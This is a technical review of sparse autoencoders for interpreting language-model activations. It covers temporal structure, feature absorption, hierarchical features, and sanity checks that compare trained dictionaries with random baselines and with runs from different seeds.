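Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with too few active latents breaks a smooth surface into patches. Suppose the surface has $m$ dimensions around some point and the SAE activates only $K<m$ latents per input. As long as the same $K$ latents stay active, the reconstructions lie in a flat region of at most $K$ dimensions, which cannot cover the surface there. To keep the error low, the SAE has to change its set of active latents somewhere nearby. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

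Curvature can cause switching even when $K$ is not below $m$. On a circle of radius 1 around $b$, with one latent active at a time, each latent can reconstruct only points along its own direction, so four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained and twelve leave 2.3%. A larger dictionary lowers the error by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, but neighbouring points on either side of a boundary share no active latent. With two latents active at a time, four latents at right angles reconstruct the whole circle exactly, but the active pair still changes every quarter turn.

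The theorem may apply less often than it seems to. Nearest-neighbour estimates put the intrinsic dimension of many layers at about 20, while many SAEs use 32 to 128 latents per token. The rise in $r_t$ does not establish how often the theorem applies, because $r_t$ counts linear directions across all texts, whereas $m$ is the dimension of the surface around one point.

### Whether the mismatch does damage

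Dependence between tokens cannot by itself distort an SAE's dictionary, even if the prior wrongly assumes that tokens are independent. The expected SAE loss depends only on the distribution of single activations, so shuffling all the training tokens, as most SAE recipes do, leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if a coin's tosses tend to repeat, the share of heads over many tosses still approaches the true probability, though more slowly. The SAE does lose the chance to use context when one activation is ambiguous. The prior can do more harm where it is also wrong about single tokens, for example if later tokens have more active features than a fixed $K$ allows.

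To look for actual damage, Lubana and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with their variant that separates predictable from novel information. The method, called Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as

$$x_t\approx Dz_{p,t}+Dz_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictive code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with weights determined by the current token. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then maps the remainder, $x_t-Dz_{p,t}$, to the sparse novel code $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel code has to be independent across tokens.

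Temporal Feature Analysis and several SAEs were trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance. The table compares the two codes with a TopK SAE. The similarity scores, computed on children's stories, measure how well a code preserves the relations between tokens in the slowly or quickly changing part of the activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

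| Measure | TopK SAE | Predictive code | Novel code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the slow part | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to the fast part | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Variance explained alone, web text | 78% | 17% | 66% |

The predictive code supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length on web text but explained only 17% of the variance. A code that mostly reproduced an offset shared by all tokens would give a similar pattern, so some of its apparent success may come from doing what subtracting the mean activation would do.

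In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, predictive codes were much more alike within an event than across events. SAE codes showed little of this structure. Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. When they replaced the misleading sentence with an unambiguous one, the similarities between phrases in the predictive code barely changed. They take this as a sign that the code captures the correct parse. The result is hard to interpret because an average over many tokens would also change little when one word changes.

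The best evidence of damage comes from a task whose structure exists only in the context. Lubana and colleagues assigned words to the nodes of a 3×3 grid and gave the model a random walk of 500 steps. The model's activations and the predictive codes came to reflect the grid, but the SAE codes reflected it only partly. The researchers then replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. This changed the next-word predictions as the grid implies for four of the nine nodes when they used predictive codes, and for essentially none when they used SAE codes.

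Apart from the grid task, most of these tests show that SAE codes arrange information differently, not that they lose it. Averaging over earlier tokens also makes any code smoother. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) joined sentences on four subjects and measured how much more similar the codes were within a subject than across subjects. For one set of slowly changing latents, the difference in cosine similarity was 0.03 before averaging over time and 0.57 afterward. This result comes from a single sequence, but the effect is large enough that tests of temporal codes should include a moving average of an ordinary SAE's codes for comparison.

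### Later tests of temporal structure

Luo and colleagues then asked how long the signal along a latent's decoder direction lasts. With $p_j^{(t)}=d_j\cdot x_t$, and $z_{t,j}$ as the value of latent $j$ at position $t$, they defined the latent's persistence after $\tau$ tokens as

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb E[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid z_{t,j}>0]-\mathbb E[p_j]}{\mathbb E[p_j^{(t)}\mid z_{t,j}>0]-\mathbb E[p_j]} .$$

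A persistence of 1 means the signal keeps its full rise from the moment of firing, and 0 means it has returned to its average. For comparison, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the shared topic. Persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in real documents and $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the mixed ones. At these rates, persistence at 64 tokens is about a quarter of its value at 1 token in real documents, and about a fortieth in mixed ones.

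They also measured how much an SAE loses by ignoring this persistence. They added each latent's value from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the reconstruction, with one fitted weight per latent. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the previous token's latents reduced the squared error by about 0.4%, and adding latents from 16 tokens earlier reduced it by 0.02%. On Pythia-160M, the previous token's latents reduced it by 0.6 to 0.9%. Latents from unrelated documents did not reduce it at all, so the effect is real, though very small. The correction used one earlier token at a time and could not combine latents, so a more flexible model might reduce the error further.

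Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal Feature Analysis on Gemma-2-2B and got a less favourable result than the original comparison. It explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for BatchTopK, and needed an attention module with about a billion parameters. They trained it with 20 active latents in the sparse code and 500 million tokens, half as many as the original study. Because they used fewer tokens and were testing a rival to their own method, the gap may be smaller under better settings. Lubana and colleagues themselves report that training with TopK was unstable on Llama-3.1-8B, which BatchTopK fixed. In a deeper layer of that model, the novel code accounted for most of the reconstruction, and they suggest that the SAE prior may suit late layers better.

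Luo and colleagues' own method keeps the sparse encoder and gives each latent a memory:

$$h_{t,j}=\rho_j h_{t-1,j}+(1-\rho_j)a_{t,j}.$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the sparse value at the current token, $h_{t,j}$ is the value the decoder uses, and $\rho_j$ is a learned parameter. On Pythia-160M the median $\rho_j$ was about 0.13, so most latents keep little of their value beyond the next token. The slowest 1% of latents carried information about topics. A linear classifier using only these latents predicted the current subject of a text almost as well as one using latents chosen with the subject labels. The memory therefore helped sort latents by timescale, but reconstruction was no better than with BatchTopK, so the memory did not correct a large error in the ordinary SAE.

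Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead changed the loss. They reserved 20% of the latents for high-level information and trained these to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. On Gemma-2-2B, explained variance fell from 76% to 75%, while classifiers trained on the latents became better at identifying a question's subject and the passage a token came from. Comparing tokens farther apart, instead of neighbours, raised accuracy on the passage task by 11 percentage points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. Changing the assumption about how latents vary across tokens therefore changed what they encoded, with little effect on reconstruction error.

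*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that such an SAE still learns to reproduce single-token states, and proposes encoding chunks of text instead. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses whole turns of a conversation. Both replace the token as the unit of analysis, whereas the other methods connect one token's code to the next.

### Dependence between features on one token

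Dependence between features can distort the dictionary because the expected loss depends on which features occur together. Suppose that a "dog" feature is present on 10% of tokens, and a "spaniel" feature on half of those tokens and no others. Their directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are perpendicular and of unit length, and each feature has a strength of 1. On each spaniel token, a dictionary of $d_1$ and $d_2$ uses two latents, while a dictionary of $d_1$ and $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$ uses one. Both reconstruct every token exactly, but the second lowers the average L0 from 0.15 to 0.10 and the average L1 penalty from $0.15\lambda$ to about $0.12\lambda$.

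The loss is therefore lower for a dictionary in which the "dog" latent does not activate on spaniels, an effect researchers call absorption. If the two features were independent, "spaniel" would usually occur without "dog", so the dictionary would need a latent for $d_2$ alone and the merged direction would be a poor substitute. Here the independence assumption leads to a wrong dictionary even though the data are an exact sparse sum.

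The encoder adds the geometric restrictions described in the first section. Hindupur and colleagues derive them by treating the common activation rules as projections, in which the encoder computes a list of inputs and moves it to the nearest allowed code. For ReLU, the allowed codes are all non-negative lists, and for TopK, they are those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with an on-off projection. The allowed set determines the region of activations where each latent can fire, and this region must match the region a concept occupies.

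Two concepts can share a direction and differ only in strength. If they lie at distances 1 and 3 from the origin and other tokens lie at the origin, a ReLU latent can isolate the stronger concept by firing only above a distance of 2. No ReLU latent can isolate the weaker one, because no half-space contains the point at 1 but excludes those at 0 and 3. TopK selects the same latents for both concepts, because multiplying an activation by 3 doesn't change the order of TopK's inputs.

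Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE that accommodates concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and they report that it identifies concepts the standard rules miss. Researchers can use their argument to work out which failures to look for, but not how many of a language model's concepts have each geometry.

### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) study concepts arranged in a tree. Earlier work found that the directions of a parent concept and its children tend to be perpendicular, while those of siblings can overlap strongly. Costa, Fel and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality, and it conflicts with the usual hope that all feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

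When siblings overlap, a one-pass encoder can activate the latent for one that is absent. Suppose two siblings have unit directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and only the first is present, with strength 1. An encoder that uses the true directions gives the two latents inputs of 1 and 0.8, so TopK with $k=2$ may activate both. Matching pursuit, a greedy search like those in the previous section, avoids this by subtracting each latent's contribution before it chooses the next. In the example, the remainder is zero after the first step, so the absent sibling's latent stays inactive. In general, the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the direction chosen last. It need not be perpendicular to earlier choices, though Costa and colleagues found that it nearly was in practice.

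They used this search as the encoder of an SAE and trained it on synthetic trees, varying the overlap between siblings. It recovered both the overlap within levels and the separation between levels, while the standard SAEs could not recover both. Its error also falls with every extra step, so a user can allow more active latents after training, whereas an SAE trained at a fixed $k$ often gets worse when $k$ changes. Their tests on large models used DINOv2 and CLIP, which process images or match them with text, so the benefit for language models is still unproved. Matching pursuit also leaves the incentive for absorption in place, because with one step per token, the merged "dog and spaniel" direction would still reconstruct a spaniel token perfectly and neither separate direction would.

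### How sparsity suppresses distributed variation

A group of features can also be silent together on most tokens and active together on the rest. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this case for text in which a model reasons step by step. They describe an activation on such text as

$$x=a\,v_1+b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $g$ captures everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is Gaussian, spreads evenly over $q$ directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all the true directions, so any loss comes only from the sparsity penalty.

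With perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero. Each coefficient of the varying part has a standard deviation of only $b/\sqrt q$, so more of them fall below the threshold as $q$ grows. With $u=\lambda\sqrt q/(2b)$, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of this part of the code is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}.$$

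When $a=b=1$, the cue and the varying part contribute equally to the activation. With $\lambda=0.4$, the cue has a coefficient of 0.8 for every $q$. The varying part keeps 50% of its squared length when it spreads over 4 directions, 15% over 25, and 1.2% over 100, where the code contains almost nothing but the cue.

Ma and colleagues call the model stylised, and it leaves out ways training could respond. If certain combinations of the $q$ directions recur, a larger dictionary can give them latents of their own. A smaller $\lambda$ also preserves more of the variation. The variation that is lost adds to the reconstruction error, so it can be detected. The analysis fits best where a concept varies in many directions at once, with no favoured combinations.

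They also tested latents that earlier methods would select as reasoning features because they respond more to reasoning text than to other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated 45 to 90% of these candidates. None of the remaining candidates they examined met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself. The theorem would predict this result, but a different mechanism could also produce it. Directions that detect particular words have the heaviest tails, so a sparse method would find them easily even if the sparsity penalty suppressed nothing.

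### Checks on a trained SAE

**Error and L0 by position.** This test groups held-out tokens by their position in the text, excluding the start token, and divides the SAE's error by the variance within each group. An error that rises with position at constant L0 is consistent with features accumulating over the text, as is Engels and colleagues' observation that SAEs reconstruct the first 200 tokens more easily. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may respond to extra features by activating more latents, so for them the test also plots L0 by position. If the error rises because the budget of active latents is too small for late tokens, a second SAE trained with a larger budget should show a smaller difference in error between early and late tokens.

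To test for correlation across lags, one can compute the persistence measure $R_j(\tau)$ for latents that fire at least a few hundred times, both in real documents and in documents made from unrelated sentences. One can then fit the correction from earlier latents on one set of documents and measure its gain on another. $R_j(\tau)$ shows whether tokens are dependent, and the gain shows how much reconstruction error this dependence could remove. The evidence so far suggests clear persistence and a gain below 1%.

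**Co-activation.** For a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, begin with the spread of the number of active latents per token. If latent $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the variance of this number is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\le L_0 .$$

If an SAE has an average L0 of 60 and its latents fire independently, the standard deviation of L0 across tokens should be at most 7.7. A standard deviation of 30 would mean that latents tend to fire together. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents per token, so this test can't show whether its latents fire independently.

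Comparing how often two latents fire together in the real codes and in shuffled codes helps identify the pairs responsible. Two latents that fire on 1% and 2% of a million tokens should coincide about 200 times if they are independent. Shuffling by shifting each latent's whole sequence of values by a different random distance breaks the alignment between latents but keeps each one's runs of activity, which matter because neighbouring tokens are dependent. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so some will have extreme counts by chance, and the shuffled codes show how extreme those can be. Pairs in which one latent almost never fires without the other are candidates for a hierarchy. Absorption has the opposite effect, because a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on spaniel tokens co-occurs with the "spaniel" latent *less* than chance predicts. Checking for absorption therefore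 requires labelled examples of the parent concept.

**Error inside a known curve.** Collect activations on the seven weekday names in many contexts. Let $\delta_i$ be the average activation for day $i$ minus the average over all days, and let $\hat\delta_i$ be the same quantity for the reconstructions. The share of the differences between days that the SAE loses is

$$\frac{\sum_i\|\delta_i-\hat\delta_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}.$$

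Overall explained variance can hide this loss. If differences between days make up 2% of the variance on these tokens, erasing them entirely adds at most two percentage points to the unexplained share. A second check is whether neighbouring days share latents. If Tuesday and Wednesday have similar activations but no latents in common, the SAE has split the circle, even if it reconstructs every day well. The same calculation on seven unrelated nouns of similar frequency gives a baseline, because an SAE may give any common word its own latent.

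## Checking the trained dictionary against random baselines

High explained variance, accurate probing and readable latents are the usual evidence that an SAE has learned real features, but they mean little if an SAE that could not have learned those features scores nearly as well. To check, researchers have frozen part of the SAE at random values, randomised the language model, retrained from different starting weights and replaced the whole dictionary with random directions. They have also used synthetic data, where the true features are known.

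### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random unit directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each sample, with strengths around 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. (A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller, nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.) Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

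When every feature was active in 0.625% of samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict sparsity limit on every sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative codes.

They then gave the features long-tailed activation rates, from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

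Rare features have little influence on the loss. In this dataset, a feature's contribution to the variance is nearly proportional to its rate, so the most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of the variance and the most frequent 43% supply about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the features and lose only about 1% of the variance.

The L1 and TopK priors both assume that all latents have the same rate. This is false for language, where words and topics occur at very different rates. Explained variance does not measure how many rare features an SAE has missed. Three of the four designs failed even when the rates were equal, so unequal rates are not the only problem.

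The encoder probably caused much of the remaining error. If TopK recovered the most frequent 43% of features, its dictionary covered nearly all the activity but still left 29% of the variance unexplained. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the other features disturb each latent's input by about $\sqrt{20/100}=0.45$, compared with 0.19 in the earlier example of 80 active features in 2,304 dimensions. If real activations resemble that example, the synthetic test is harder than the real task, so its recovery rates are not estimates of recovery in language models.

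Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK with 20 active latents and JumpReLU with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.50 for JumpReLU.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues limited what an SAE could learn. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension and 500 million training tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

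- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting directions, so training can change only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test that replaces some latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country in the model's output without changing other attributes, such as the language spoken.

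| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents from the passages that activated it most, then had a second copy use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They summarise their results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three of the baseline scores. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which reached only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 on editing comes from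 the soft-frozen decoder, which reached only 0.66 on probing.

The appendix to the same paper is more favourable to training. It reports 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and the baselines, covering three layers, two SAE designs and five versions of the baselines. Trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equal performance. On layer 19, a classifier using five latents from the trained BatchTopK SAE had an error rate of 10%, compared with 17% for one using five latents from the best baseline.

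Editing scores provide little information on two of the three layers. The score is the average of how well an edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in the table from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. When they drew directions evenly from the whole space instead, explained variance was 43%, so matching the covariance closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and the trained SAE.

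A frozen decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly latents fire. The frozen encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two scores, and it did worse. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, and its single-latent probing accuracy was 0.64. Some of that accuracy is due to chance, because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents. The probing gain from whitening on SAEBench should be tested against the same controls before it is treated as evidence of better features.

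### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. At the limit, a decoder direction has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is its random start and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. The learned part supplies 36% of the squared length. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given feature $f$, so training can set $u$ close to $f$ and give the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with it. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.1.

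Several latents together can match $f$ more closely than one can. If four latents with unrelated starting directions all learn $u=f$ and fire equally, their sum contains $2.4f$ and a random remainder of length about 1.6, so its similarity with $f$ is about 0.83.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match between one latent and one feature, but not the partial alignment described above. Their tests suggest that partial alignment matters. When each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, its learned part could have a length of only 0.31, yet the SAE explained 69% of the variance, compared with 43% when directions drawn in the same way were fixed. The editing score rose from 0.56 to 0.68, while the single-latent probing score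 fell slightly.

The soft-frozen baseline is based on an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training. If an SAE reaches most of its final score before its directions have moved far, the score is poor evidence about those directions.

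### SAEs on randomly initialised language models

Another kind of control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random Pythia models on interpretability as well as reconstruction. The random models had either their initial weights or random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge which marked tokens actually activated the latent. Latents from the random models scored close to those from the trained models, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance in the control with fresh Gaussian embeddings.

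Their suggestion that random layers preserve sparse structure holds exactly for a linear layer. If $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon .$$

The sparse code $z$ stays the same when the dictionary and the noise change, so a word that is rare in the text remains a rare cause of the activations. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through an untrained two-layer network with a nonlinearity. The outputs had similarly sparse codes whether the inputs were sparse or Gaussian, which suggests the network itself created some of the sparsity.

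The random models' latents were simpler. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary, which is low when the latent responds to one or a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. An automated interpretability score does not penalise simple latents, because a description such as "fires on this word" is easy to verify. Reporting entropy beside the score would help distinguish single-token latents from those that respond to something broader.

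### Agreement between seeds

Whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating an SAE's dictionary doesn't change how well it fits them. Two SAEs trained on such data with different seeds should therefore agree no better than chance. If two SAEs do agree better than chance, their training data must be distributed differently along some directions than others.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. Two latents counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones in the same space would have a similarity of only about 0.16.

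On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high interpretability scores. Agreement between seeds therefore showed a difference between the trained and random models that automated interpretability scores would not have shown. The low stability in the random model also makes it unlikely that word frequencies alone explain the agreement in the trained model.

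Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. This fits the result on synthetic data that SAEs recover frequent features more reliably. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Together, the unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but found each of the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. An SAE can therefore recover a plane reliably even though the directions it learns within the plane depend on the seed.

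The activation rule affects stability as well:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Choosing the most stable design would mean choosing the L1 penalty, even though TopK recovered known features best in the synthetic test. Stability does not guarantee correctness, because every run can make the same mistake. In the earlier example of "dog" and "spaniel", the merged direction has a lower loss than the true one, so SAEs with different seeds could all learn the merged direction.

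Agreement between seeds also depends on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs with different seeds shared 92% of their directions with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with only 15 latents, and cites Paulo and Belrose's figure of about 30% for large SAEs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features survive a change of seed. These studies use different matching rules, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

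### Reconstruction improves before features settle

SAEs can need much more data to learn reproducible features than to reconstruct activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched each SAE's latents one to one with the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both matchings paired it with the same reference latent, and a strict match if both similarities also exceeded 0.7. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows the average shortfall from the reference on SAEBench's loss score.

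| Training activations | Consistent counterpart | Strict match | Shortfall in loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.002 |

The loss score was almost unchanged while the share of strict matches rose thirteenfold. ReLU SAEs showed the same trend, with strict matches rising from 28% to 47%.

This experiment compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data rather than with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. Shared initial weights could explain many of the consistent counterparts, especially if decoder directions stay close to their initial values. The effect of data may also be confounded with the effect of training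 time. The paper reports that every data budget used the same number of training steps and that each activation was used only once, but both cannot be true if the batch size was fixed.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that optimisation succeeds and that all the solutions that minimise the loss contain the same features. Gaussian data violate the second assumption, so if the activations were Gaussian, more data would not make a dictionary reproducible.

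They also tried choosing activations far from those already selected, instead of sampling at random. On Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activations had norms 19 to 29% larger. This selection raised interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worsened reconstruction. The choice of training sample can therefore raise an interpretability score without making the dictionary more faithful.

### A random dictionary in a matching task

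The clearest win for a trained dictionary over a random one comes from a task that uses many latents at once. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tried to find the same item in two different notations, such as one theorem written for the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light. They ran both versions through Gemma-2-9B, encoded the activations with a Gemma Scope SAE and averaged the codes over tokens. They then multiplied each latent by

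$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $n_i$ is the number that activate latent $i$. A latent active on every item thus gets a weight of zero. The best match is the item whose weighted code has the highest cosine similarity.

The baseline replaces the SAE encoder with 131,072 random directions, the same number as in the real SAE, and uses one threshold for all of them. About 123 random latents were active per token, compared with 128 in the SAE. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the correct item's position in the ranking, so 1 is perfect.

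| Task | Original activation | Whitened activation | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.946 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.786 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| NELL to DBpedia (knowledge graphs) | 0.931 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
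| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.136 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

The weighted SAE significantly beat the weighted random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied it in the other. Width, average sparsity and rarity weighting are therefore not enough to explain its success. Without the weighting, the SAE often did no better than the random dictionary. One latent for mathematical or programming notation fires on 99% of ordinary tokens, and latents like it dominate the similarity between unweighted codes.

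The random dictionary was weaker than it needed to be. The typical token activated only 50 of its latents, because a few tokens activated very many, and 11% of its latents never fired in the calibration sample. Yang and colleagues gave it no offset to subtract and no information about the covariance. A shared offset would push the same random latents above the threshold on most tokens, and the rarity weighting would then remove them. A random dictionary applied to centred and whitened activations would be a fairer baseline.

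The whitened activations partly address this problem, since they use the covariance without any dictionary. They scored 0.20 lower than the SAE on Metamath and 0.11 lower on HOL Light, but slightly higher on the knowledge graphs. Yang and colleagues estimated the covariance from the items in each task, which for the theorems was about 500 items in several thousand dimensions. Whitening with a covariance estimated from millions of tokens might score higher, so the comparison suggests but doesn't establish that the SAE captures structure beyond covariance.

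The results of the matching study and the frozen baselines differ partly because the tests measure different things. Single-latent probing tests whether any one latent among tens of thousands happens to track a broad concept. Matching uses the whole code, and on the knowledge-graph and terminology tasks, latents that fire on fewer than 0.1% of tokens account for 87 to 94% of the similarity. Low-frequency latents also tend to be less reproducible between seeds. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the test with retrained SAEs, so it is unclear whether training with a new seed would produce the same latents or different ones that work equally well.

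### Results that would count as evidence

A result is evidence of structure beyond the mean and covariance only if artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance would not produce it. The prediction is clearest for agreement between training runs with different seeds. Gaussian data have preferred directions only where the covariance distinguishes them, as with one dominant component, so most latents in a large dictionary should not reappear when the seed changes. If half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run on real activations, but only 5% did so on the Gaussian data, the difference would show that the real activations have preferred directions that the covariance cannot explain. Artificial data that also matched the variation in token length would rule out that variation as the cause.

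The advantage of a trained SAE over one with a frozen decoder also needs to be compared between real activations and surrogate data. Training can improve a dictionary even on Gaussian data, because the encoder and decoder adapt to each other, so explaining more variance in all 30 comparisons does not by itself show that the trained SAE found sparse features. A larger advantage on real activations than on the surrogate data, at equal L0, would be evidence for structure that only the real activations have. For matching tasks, the corresponding evidence would be that the trained SAE clearly outperforms well-estimated whitened activations, and still does after retraining with new seeds.

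High explained variance, a high average interpretability score, good single-latent probing and a low share of dead latents do not show such structure on their own. An SAE can achieve each of these when some of its components are random, when the language model is randomly initialised, or when the data has no features. An editing score near 0.5 is not evidence of such structure either.

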